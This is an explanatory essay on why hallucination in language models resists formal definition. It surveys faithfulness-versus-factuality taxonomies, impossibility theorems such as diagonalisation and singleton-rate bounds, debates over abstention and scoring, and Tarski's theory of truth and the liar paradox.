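# Why "fact" and "correctness" are hard to define formally for language-model hallucination

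## What a formal definition of hallucination must supply

In AI research, a hallucination is fluent output from a language model that is incorrect by some standard. People often recognise one at a glance, but it is much harder to write a rule that identifies all and only the incorrect outputs without further human judgement. Most of the difficulty lies in defining "fact" and "correct", and it would remain even if language models worked quite differently.

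A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to strings of text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole string $w_0 w_1 \dots w_{n-1}$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(w_0 \dots w_{n-1}) = p(w_0)\prod_{t=1}^{n-1} p(w_t \mid w_0 \dots w_{t-1})$$

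To answer a question, a language model treats the question as the beginning of a string and adds likely tokens one at a time until it reaches a stopping point. Developers set the probabilities by training the model on a very large body of text, then on sample tasks and human feedback. The formula for these probabilities doesn't refer to truth, so a false sentence can be a very probable continuation and as fluent as a true one.

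In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it output 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. The birthday error is clear without any theory, because a person has only one birthday and at least two of the three dates had to be false, but other cases are much less clear.

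### One word, several standards

According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), "hallucination" first referred to something useful in computer vision, such as filling in detail missing from a blurred or damaged picture. Researchers who worked on text later used the word for a fault, but which fault they meant depended on the task.

In machine translation, "hallucination" meant a drastic error. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material", so a mistranslated verb would not qualify. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, likewise put hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors. They studied detached outputs, which have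 little or no relation to the source, and oscillatory outputs, which repeat words or phrases without cause. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) warns that hallucinations in translation are unlike those in summarisation or question answering.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter standard for summaries. A summary contains a hallucination if the input document fails to support any stretch of its words, though paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document are allowed. Trained annotators, three per summary, applied this test to one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles, written by four automatic systems and by the journalists themselves. More than 70 per cent of the summaries contained hallucinations.

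Two labels from this line of work are now standard. Ji and colleagues define an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article reports that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, and the summary adds that China has begun them, the addition is extrinsic.

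An extrinsic hallucination may be true, in which case Maynez and colleagues call it a factual hallucination. For example, one of the BBC articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London but did not give the year of the election. The journalist's summary and one model's summary both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept factual hallucinations, but noted that the field had no consensus on the matter. These were rare in the systems they tested, where over 90 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

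Researchers draw the line between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in different places. One system in Maynez and colleagues' study wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentioned Khan and the office but did not confirm that he had ever held it. Maynez and colleagues class the phrase as intrinsic because it misuses material from the document. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, it would be extrinsic if the article simply leaves the point open. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, so a correct "2016" would not count as a hallucination for them. In translation, Ji and colleagues list "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" as an extrinsic hallucination because the Chinese source said only that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday. They also report that most translation researchers reserve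 "hallucination" for output completely disconnected from its source, and by that standard the sentence is only a bad translation.

In open question answering, the user supplies no document to check the answer against, as when someone asks a chatbot who won a prize. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as models became more capable, the word widened to cover fluent content that is false of the world, often with no account of which world knowledge counts. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (Van Deemter, 2024) explains the problem this creates. When a model is given an input to express, an evaluator can ask whether the output follows from it. In unrestricted question answering, it is hard to name such an input, so the evaluator has to ask whether the output is objectively true.

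Newer papers add further standards. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as a hallucination if the model's training data do not support it. Taken literally, that rule counts a lucky true guess as a hallucination but not a falsehood copied from the training data. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose reserving the word for errors that a model states with confidence and classifying hedged answers and "I don't know" separately. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. An earlier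 review across fourteen databases, *AI Hallucinations* by Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), also found no consistent usage.

The argument over confidence is legitimate, but it does not remove the problem of defining correctness. Kim and colleagues count a confident answer as a hallucination only if it is also wrong, and they judge whether it is wrong against a gold answer that they take as given.

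### Faithful, factually correct, and in agreement with the answer key

Liu and colleagues give an example of an answer that researchers could judge in opposite ways. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open question answering might not, because it is true.

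Two terms distinguish these verdicts. Faithfulness means that the given source supports every claim in the output, whether or not the source is right. Factual correctness means that no claim in the output is false, whether or not a given source states it. The reply about Holmes is factually correct but unfaithful. If a newspaper misprints the year of the Ebola approval as 2021 and a summary repeats it, the summary is faithful but factually incorrect. Ji and colleagues point out that some authors treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes "factuality" another name for faithfulness. They side with Maynez and colleagues, who measure factuality against world knowledge.

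Ground truth is the set of answers or labels that an evaluation treats as correct. People compile it, so it can differ from the truth. In a test on birthdays, the ground truth is the date in the evaluator's file, and a typing error there would turn the right answer into a "hallucination". Liu and colleagues ask what a developer has measured when reporting that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". At a minimum, the developer has measured a drop in disagreements with some ground truth, but the figure means little unless we know whether whoever compiled that ground truth was checking for faithfulness, factual correctness or something else.

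### What "formal" demands

A formal definition is a rule, stated in mathematics or logic, that settles for every output whether it is correct, with no further judgement. It amounts to a function $V$ that takes an input $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a verdict:

$$V(x, y) \in \{\text{correct}, \text{incorrect}\}$$

A formal definition of hallucination must supply a function that returns a verdict for every output, including those its author never imagined. Whoever applies the function may calculate and look things up in a source it specifies, but may not use their own judgment.

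For some tasks, it is easy to supply a rule that decides whether an output is correct. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) had models list every two-character string made from the letters a and b. An output is correct if it contains aa, ab, ba and bb and no other string. The experimenters had to decide whether a list could repeat strings, and they allowed it. With that settled, a very short program can check any list, and any two people who apply the rule will agree.

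None of the definitions from translation and summarisation is formal in this sense, because somebody has to judge whether a translation is "untethered" or whether a document "supports" a phrase. Van Deemter shows that classification schemes can disagree even when the source contains only three items: x is a restaurant, its food is Italian, and its prices are low. Dušek and Kasner's scheme classifies the outputs "x is a veggie restaurant" and "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" the same way, as hallucination together with omission. Ji and colleagues' scheme classifies the first as extrinsic hallucination and the second as intrinsic. Van Deemter proposes asking only about logical consequence: whether the output follows from the input, whether the input follows from the output, and, if neither holds, whether they contradict each other. This is much more precise, but it still requires both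 the input and the output to have a definite meaning. In one of his examples, the data put the temperature above 22 °C and the output is "It's a warm day". We cannot determine whether the output follows from the data until somebody defines "warm".

Formal notation can hide a judgement just as ordinary words can. For example, a definition of hallucination could use $\mathrm{Supp}(d, c) = 1$ to mean "document $d$ supports claim $c$". Unless the definition also fixes the value of $\mathrm{Supp}$ for every document and claim, an annotator still has to decide whether $d$ supports $c$.

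A formal definition of hallucination need not provide a practical way to check whether an output is a hallucination. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", defines exactly when one formula follows from another, so every case has a correct answer, even though no program can decide them all.

Xu and colleagues asked whether developers could ever eliminate hallucination completely. Experiments cannot answer this because nobody can test every possible input. A proof might, but it would need a formal definition of hallucination. They call formally defining hallucination in the real world "extremely difficult". Hallucination is a factual or logical error, so its definition must specify when a sentence is wrong, which depends on what the sentence means. In their view, formally defining semantics, or meaning, in the real world is still an open problem.

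They give the reason in one sentence and cite van Deemter's article and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on theories of meaning. Van Deemter's examples support it to an extent. But an open problem has not been shown to be unsolvable, and this one doesn't arise in the task of listing strings, because the question there already has an exact meaning.

Xu and colleagues therefore define a simplified world in which a function $f$ gives the one correct output $f(s)$ for every input string $s$. Hallucination is a mismatch between the model's output and $f(s)$. In one of their examples, $s$ is the question whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, and $f(s)$ is "Fish." This definition is enough to prove that every computable language model hallucinates with respect to some such $f$. Xu and colleagues set aside the problem of how to determine $f$ for the questions that people really ask.

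### The decisions a definer must take

Anyone who wants a definition for real questions has to construct $f$, or something that does the same work. This takes a series of choices, and mathematics alone does not make them. Liu and colleagues, who build their own definition from a reference world, a view of it and a policy for conflicts, call the extraction of claims from an answer "a design decision" for whoever creates the evaluation. The description fits the other steps equally well. In the order in which a definer meets them, they are these:

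1. Fix the meaning of each sentence by giving its truth conditions, that is, how the world would have to be for the sentence, as used on that occasion, to be true.
2. Specify which answers to a question are right, including when the question has more than one reading or more than one good answer.
3. Divide the output into claims, which are statements that one can judge by themselves.
4. Choose the reference against which to check the claims, whether a document, a database, a simulated environment or the world itself.
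5. Settle whose account has authority where places, institutions or experts differ.
6. List the verdicts that a claim can receive, such as true, false or unknown, and state how they combine into a verdict on the whole output.
7. Test whether people, and automatic graders (programs, often language models themselves, that label outputs as correct or incorrect), reach the same verdicts when they apply the definition.

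## Defining hallucination by assuming the correct answers are given

A theorist can postpone all seven decisions by assuming that someone has already made them. The theorist then takes a set of correct outputs as given and counts everything outside the set as hallucination. Most mathematical work on hallucination does this, because it lets theorists prove that certain errors are unavoidable and calculate how common they must be.

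### One correct output for every input

Xu and colleagues make the strongest assumption, that a function $f$ gives the one correct output for every input. They also assume that $f$ is computable, meaning some program can work out $f(s)$ for any string $s$ in finite time. They treat a language model as a computable function too, and ignore its internal workings. In training, the model receives pairs $(s, f(s))$ one after another and may change after each pair. It is free of hallucination with respect to $f$ only if, at some stage of training, it outputs $f(s)$ for every string $s$.

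To prove that no model can reach this standard for every $f$, they use diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, list all the input strings, and make a table of every model's answer to every input. Here is an invented corner of such a table, with three models and three inputs:

| | Is a shark a fish or a mammal? | What is 2 + 3? | What is the capital of France? |
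|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Fish** | 5 | Paris |
| Model 2 | Mammal | **5** | Lyon |
| Model 3 | Fish | 6 | **Paris** |
| $f$ | Mammal | 6 | Lyon |

The last row shows how to construct $f$. Its value can be any string other than Model 1's answer on the first input, Model 2's on the second, and Model 3's on the third. Each model then differs from $f$ on at least one input, so all three hallucinate with respect to $f$. The full table has infinitely many rows and columns, with a separate row for each stage of each model's training, but the procedure is the same. $f$ is computable because a program can find its value for the tenth input by running the tenth model on that input and returning a different string.

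The argument works for any list of models that a program can generate. According to Xu and colleagues, one such list contains every existing language model, since they all run in polynomial time (their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). The argument also works for a list of one model, so every computable model hallucinates with respect to some computable $f$.

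A single error might not matter much, so Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which the correct output for the tenth input must differ from the answers of all the first ten models. In the table above, "Lyon" could no longer be the correct output for the third input because Model 2 gives that answer, but "Nice" could. The tenth model is then wrong about the tenth input and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors.

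They infer that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work, whatever the prompt. They exempt systems that consult databases or calculators, because such systems get information about $f$ from outside the training pairs.

### Valid strings and errors

A function with one output per input cannot represent questions with several acceptable answers. Kalai and colleagues instead take a finite set of plausible strings and split it into valid strings $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. Any number of strings can be valid, including "I don't know". They study the base model, the model after the first stage of training, on text alone. They assume that the training text contains no errors and ask how often the base model will still produce them.

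Their answer relies on a comparison with a different task, which is to tell valid strings from errors. Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities decide each item. If the model gives a string a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors, the string counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

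$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times (\text{misclassification rate}) \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The error rate is the probability that the model outputs a string in $\mathcal{E}$. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the rule gets wrong. The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. It is the difference between how often the model's own output has a probability above that threshold and how often the training text does.

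The bound follows from the two ways the rule can fail. It accepts an error only when the model gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so if it accepts many errors, the model must output errors often. It rejects a valid string only when the model gives that string a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less. If much of the training text consists of such low-probability strings, then so does much of the model's output, to within $\delta$. Valid strings can account for only a little of this output, since there are $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of failure can occur on only half of the test.

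Take a birthday, with 364 wrong dates for one right date, and suppose that the rule misclassifies 25 per cent of the items and that $\delta = 0$. The error rate is then at least

$$2 \times 0.25 - \frac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 0.497$$

A model that sorts three-quarters of the items correctly is therefore wrong about half the time when it has to produce a date itself.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why $\delta$ should be small in a base model. The first stage of training, which produces the base model, minimises a penalty for giving low probability to the training text. If $\delta$ were not close to zero, training would not have reached a minimum, because scaling the probabilities of all the strings above the threshold up or down would reduce the penalty further.

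Their most concrete result concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so the model either has seen it or has not. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate the probability of meeting something not yet seen. In full, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent and has three corrections:

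$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; \text{singleton rate} \;-\; \left(\delta + \frac{2}{m} + \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a billion examples, 364 wrong dates per person, a singleton rate of 20 per cent and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19 per cent. The bound cannot be made much stronger, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate.

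Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) restates it in terms of the missing mass, the total probability of statements absent from the training data. A calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate roughly equal to the missing mass if true statements are rare among the unseen ones and no unseen statement is especially likely to be true.

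Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that uses a database of answers and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It makes no errors, which the bound allows because the system is badly calibrated ($\delta$ is large). Chatbots have also had further training, which can worsen the base model's calibration, so the bound may guarantee very little about them.

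### True statements as an unknown language

In the theory of formal languages, a language is a set of strings. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an adversary secretly picks a language $K$ from a known list of candidates. The adversary then reveals the strings of $K$ one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal them all. After each one, an algorithm has to output a string in $K$ that has not yet been revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether its output is correct. The algorithm generates in the limit if it makes no mistakes after some point.

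A simplified version of one of their examples uses integers in place of sentences. The candidates are "all integers from 0 upwards", "all integers from −1 upwards", "all integers from −2 upwards" and so on, together with "all integers". Generation is easy here because every candidate contains all the positive integers, so the algorithm can always output a positive integer larger than any number it has seen.

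However, the algorithm cannot be guaranteed to work out which language $K$ is. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "from 0 upwards", which it must eventually do in case $K$ is that language. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm guesses "from −1 upwards", and then reveals −2. If this goes on forever, the adversary reveals every integer, so $K$ is "all integers" and the algorithm has guessed wrongly infinitely many times. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin established decades ago that identifying the language is impossible for most lists of candidates, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

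Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, interpret $K$ as the facts of the world and treat everything outside it as "unambiguously incorrect". In the integer example, an algorithm that outputs only positive numbers never hallucinates, but it leaves out every negative number in $K$. They show that if identification is impossible on a list, an algorithm cannot both avoid hallucination and cover all of $K$. Their proof applies to every model that writes one token at a time. To do both in the integer example, an algorithm would have to determine where $K$ begins. Under their standard, a model fails if it could output even one incorrect string, however improbable. As Kalai and Vempala observe, most language models give every string some positive probability, so they fail automatically.

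A program that checks somebody else's model faces the same obstacle. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, consider a detector that sees examples from $K$, can test which strings the model outputs, and must decide whether any of them lie outside $K$. Suppose the model outputs every integer. It doesn't hallucinate if $K$ is all the integers, but it does if $K$ contains only the integers from −1,000 up. The correct examples the detector has seen may fit both possibilities, however many there are. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from correct examples alone is possible exactly when identification is.

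Detection becomes possible if the detector also receives incorrect strings labeled as incorrect. It only has to wait until one of these strings appears among the model's outputs, and this works for every countable collection of candidates. Karbasi and colleagues take the result as theoretical support for training with expert feedback. But an expert who labels a statement "incorrect" must already have some standard of correctness, so this method depends on the standard that a definition is supposed to supply.

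Real models keep making mistakes, so Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow errors to continue forever as long as they make up at most a fraction $\beta$ of the steps in the long run. This allowance isn't needed for countable collections of languages, but it matters a great deal for uncountable ones. For every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection that an algorithm can generate with error rate $\beta$ but no lower. They also construct a collection on which an adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

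They also point out that a low error rate can be misleading. An algorithm that repeats its correct strings often and its incorrect ones rarely will make few errors per step, even if a large fraction of the different strings it outputs are wrong. To rule out this case, they prove separate results for algorithms that are not allowed to repeat strings. Anyone reporting a hallucination rate for a real model has to make the same choice between counting errors over all outputs and counting them over distinct outputs.

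### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot eliminate hallucination in the real world, because the formal world of $f$ is part of it. This is true in one sense, since "What is the value of $f$ for this string?" is a real question with a definite answer once somebody has fixed the list of models and the rule for constructing $f$.

But the question in the table is whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, and the right answer is "Fish". The construction makes "Mammal" correct only because Model 1 output "Fish". For the same reason, it counts "5" and "Paris" as hallucinations. The theorem shows that every model fails at some computable task, but that task may be one nobody would ever set.

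Xu and colleagues state their practical conclusion for models that people use as "general problem solvers". If that means learning every computable function from examples, the result does show that no model can do it. They also prove a version for orderings, which they connect with rankings of films and the chronology of events, but the ordering that a given model gets wrong is again constructed to make that model fail. Their separate examples, such as problems in logic that no program can solve in every case, don't depend on an $f$ constructed for a particular model, but the correct output in those examples already has an exact definition.

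Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts that the theorems are formally valid but objects to their assumptions. He argues that an adversarial world can make any answer wrong, and that people don't use "hallucination" to mean errors that arise because an outside standard has shifted. He also objects to assigning each input a single correct string, because a sentence can have many meanings and the same meaning can be expressed in many ways. Both objections seem right to the extent that the aim is to define hallucination as people ordinarily use the word.

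His objection to infinity is weaker. The proof that a model makes infinitely many errors needs infinitely many inputs, whereas real inputs and outputs have limited length. In theory, then, developers could put every possible case into the training data. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, so nobody could do this in practice.

A better reason to discount the infinitely many errors is that they may almost never occur. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, show that good enough data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even though errors remain among the infinitely many inputs. They argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the data or the algorithm explains it, not the diagonal argument. Their proof shows that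 suitable data and a suitable algorithm exist, but not that anyone could produce them.

Bowen Xu accepts this conclusion for what he calls a closed world, where the training data adequately represent the questions the model will face. But he thinks an intelligent system has to work in an open world, where the future may not resemble the past and new tasks keep appearing. He separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, the model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct it. In false generalisation, the model extends its experience to a new case and gets it wrong, like a turkey that has been fed every morning and expects to be fed on the day of its slaughter. He considers false generalisation inevitable. He excludes errors that are merely out of date, such as naming Chang'an, a former capital of China, as the present one.

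The open-world argument is closer to real use than the diagonal one, but it proves something weaker than "inevitable" hallucination. If nothing guarantees that past regularities will continue, then nothing guarantees that the model will be right, but it could still be right. More importantly for defining hallucination, Bowen Xu also takes the correct answers as given. He describes a false generalisation as one that diverges from "an accepted standard". His example is the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, which diverges from the standard that the Sun is, and he adds that people can challenge this standard in turn.

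### Whether "I don't know" is an error

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything hallucinates, under Xu and colleagues' definition, on every input for which $f(s)$ is some other string. Under Kalai and colleagues' definition, it never makes an error, because they count "I don't know" as a valid response. The results differ only because the two groups assumed different sets of correct outputs.

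Xu and colleagues depart from their own definition when they discuss refusals. They remark that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one, and that "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." But under their definition a refusal counts as a hallucination, because it differs from $f(s)$ just as a wrong answer does. The remark makes sense only if refusals are a separate category from right and wrong answers. Much of the theorem still holds with that change, because whenever the model answers a question outside its training data, one can construct an $f$ that makes the answer wrong.

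Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, makes the change explicit. His systems answer yes-or-no questions with "Yes", "No" or "Abstain", and only an incorrect "Yes" or "No" is a hallucination. A system can avoid hallucination by always abstaining, so he asks how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. In one case, the questions are whether a consistent formal theory that contains enough arithmetic proves a given sentence. Imamura shows that no program that always finishes can answer "Yes" to every sentence the theory proves and "No" to every sentence it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the others. For simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only, such a program does exist. He stresses that this is a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

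Abstention means losing valid answers even where the questions are not so hard. In a simulation reported in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model with a hallucination rate of 25 per cent had to withhold 52 per cent of its valid answers to bring the rate down to 5 per cent. Bowen Xu also objects to abstention as a cure, arguing that a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1\*2, and that if it says "I don't know" to everything it hasn't memorised, it is no better than a database.

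How evaluators score "I don't know" also affects what models learn to do. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing can raise a score but never lower it, so developers who optimise for such scores teach their models to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$, and that a wrong answer should lose $t/(1-t)$ points while "I don't know" scores zero. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. The evaluator still needs to know which answers are wrong to apply this penalty.

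### The theorems hold wherever the line falls

Kalai and colleagues let $\mathcal{E}$ be any subset of the plausible strings. Their proof uses only the number of plausible strings inside and outside $\mathcal{E}$ and the probabilities the model assigns them, not their meanings. This makes the result very general, but it cannot help anyone decide whether a disputed string belongs in $\mathcal{E}$. Two evaluators who disagree about whether the reply on Sherlock Holmes's address is an error can both apply the same bound.

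The bound requires all the training text to be valid, which depends on what counts as valid. Suppose the training text states, without mentioning fiction, that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. An evaluator who accepts truth within a story can treat this text as free of errors, but the assumption fails for one who requires statements to be true of the real world. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the training text contains errors, but nobody can tell whether it does without first deciding what an error is. They also acknowledge that some errors depend on context that the prompt leaves out, which their definition cannot represent.

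Kalavasis and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly in a footnote than in their mathematics. In the footnote, they reserve the word for plausible falsehoods of unclear origin, and exclude both falsehoods repeated from the training data, such as "The Earth is flat", and miscalculations, such as "1+1 = 3". Under their mathematical definition, if $K$ contains the facts of the world, both sentences lie outside $K$, and a model that outputs either of them counts as hallucinating.

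Karbasi and colleagues admit that some real statements may not be easy to classify as accurate or inaccurate. They argue that this strengthens their negative result, because a task that is impossible in a simplified model should be even harder in practice. That doesn't follow in general, because their result concerns an adversary who may choose any language on the list and reveal it in the least helpful order, and real conditions may be less adverse. Also, if a statement is neither accurate nor inaccurate, the detector's task is undefined rather than hard.

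Liu and colleagues treat a fixed set of correct answers as a special case of their own definition. They replace it with a truth function, which assigns a status to each claim using their reference world and conflict policy. An output counts as a hallucination if the function assigns "false" to at least one of its claims. This is an improvement because anyone using the definition must name the reference world and the policy. But the definition still takes the truth function as given, so it doesn't settle what "warm" means in van Deemter's example.

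## Stating when a sentence is true

A formal definition of correctness must first specify what each sentence means, or at least the conditions under which it is true. English has infinitely many sentences, so nobody could list these truth conditions one by one. The definition instead needs a function that takes any English sentence and returns its truth conditions. Logicians can write such functions for artificial languages, and philosophers and linguists have extended the method to large parts of English, but nobody has covered the whole language.

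### Tarski's test for a definition of truth

The method comes from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, his 1933 paper set out what a satisfactory definition of "true sentence" must achieve, then gave several such definitions for particular formal languages. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944), Tarski explained the idea less technically, starting from the example that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

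The quotation marks matter here. On the left, the quoted words name a sentence. On the right, the same words describe snow. The general pattern, schema (T), is:

$$X \text{ is true if and only if } p$$

An instance of the schema has a sentence in place of $p$ and a name of that sentence in place of $X$. Tarski counts a definition of truth as adequate if every instance of the schema follows from it. Each instance is a partial definition that covers one sentence, and the full definition has to cover all the sentences.

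The example looks trivial because the same sentence appears on both sides, but less so when the quoted sentence is in another language: "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. In Tarski's terms, the definition covers the sentences of the object language (here, French) and is written in the metalanguage (here, English). For every sentence of the object language, the metalanguage needs both a name for the sentence and a copy or translation of it.

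### A complete definition for a tiny language

Suppose a language has two names, "Paris" and "Lyon", one predicate, "is a capital", and the words "not" and "and". Three rules determine its sentences:

1. A name followed by "is a capital" is a sentence.
2. If A is a sentence, so is "not (A)".
3. If A and B are sentences, so is "(A and B)".

The second and third rules can apply again and again, so there are infinitely many sentences. Four clauses define truth for all of them:

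1. "Paris" refers to Paris, and "Lyon" refers to Lyon.
2. A name followed by "is a capital" is true if and only if the thing to which the name refers is a capital.
3. "not (A)" is true if and only if A is not true.
4. "(A and B)" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.

By clause 4, the sentence "(Paris is a capital and not (Lyon is a capital))" is true if and only if "Paris is a capital" is true and "not (Lyon is a capital)" is true. By clause 3, the second condition holds if and only if "Lyon is a capital" is not true. By clauses 1 and 2, the whole sentence is therefore true if and only if Paris is a capital and Lyon is not. The right-hand side no longer contains the word "true" and concerns only geography.

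If a language has finitely many sentences, truth can be defined by listing the true ones. Tarski's 1933 paper includes a definition of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The four clauses are better because they define truth using the structure of a sentence, so they also cover sentences that nobody has written yet.

Sentences with "all" or "some" can contain parts that are neither true nor false. In "for all x, x is a capital", the part "x is a capital" is one of these, because x does not stand for anything in particular. Tarski therefore starts with satisfaction, a relation between objects and expressions of this kind. Paris satisfies "x is a capital", but Lyon does not. The sentence "for all x, x is a capital" is true if and only if every object satisfies "x is a capital".

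Tarski's definition of truth doesn't give us a way to find out whether a sentence such as "Paris is a capital" is true. He agrees that it provides no general test for truth, and adds that in a certain sense one can prove that no such test will ever be found. Some languages do have a test, such as the language of statements about adding and multiplying real numbers, for which Tarski found a method that both defines truth and gives an algorithm for determining which statements are true.

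### Sentences about truth

The tiny language has no means of discussing its own sentences. English does, and this leads to a contradiction. Let L be the name of the following sentence:

Sentence L is not true.

Schema (T) then implies that sentence L is true if and only if sentence L is not true, which is the liar paradox. Tarski traces the paradox to two assumptions. The first is that the language can name its own sentences and has a word "true" that applies to them according to the schema. The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. He keeps the logic and gives up the first assumption, so one can define truth for a language only from outside it, in a metalanguage. Defining truth for that metalanguage requires another metalanguage, and so on.

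A chatbot could easily produce a version of the paradox. Suppose it makes ten correct statements and then adds, "At least one statement in this answer is false." If the last statement is true, one of the eleven must be false, and it can only be the last, since the other ten are correct. If the last statement is false, all eleven are true, including the last. A formal definition of hallucination must classify this output too.

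Similar reasoning leads to Tarski's undefinability theorem, which states that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The language of arithmetic is an example. One can give each of its sentences a number and then make statements about sentences by making statements about numbers. Suppose that some arithmetical formula $\mathrm{True}(n)$ held for exactly the numbers of the true sentences. A standard construction would then produce a sentence $\lambda$, with the number $\ulcorner\lambda\urcorner$, such that:

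$$\lambda \text{ is true if and only if } \mathrm{True}(\ulcorner\lambda\urcorner) \text{ does not hold}$$

But if the formula defined truth, $\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner\lambda\urcorner)$ would hold exactly when $\lambda$ is true. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists. Xu and colleagues used a similar argument when they constructed a function $f$ that differs from every model on a list. Here, $\lambda$ is constructed as a counterexample to whichever formula someone proposes.

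Truth for arithmetic can still be defined, but the theorem requires the definition to use a stronger language, such as that of set theory. Tarski says that the metalanguage, in which truth is defined, must be "essentially richer" than the object language, and that this is enough for a definition to exist. Set theory needs a stronger metalanguage too, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual solution is to define truth for it informally, in English.

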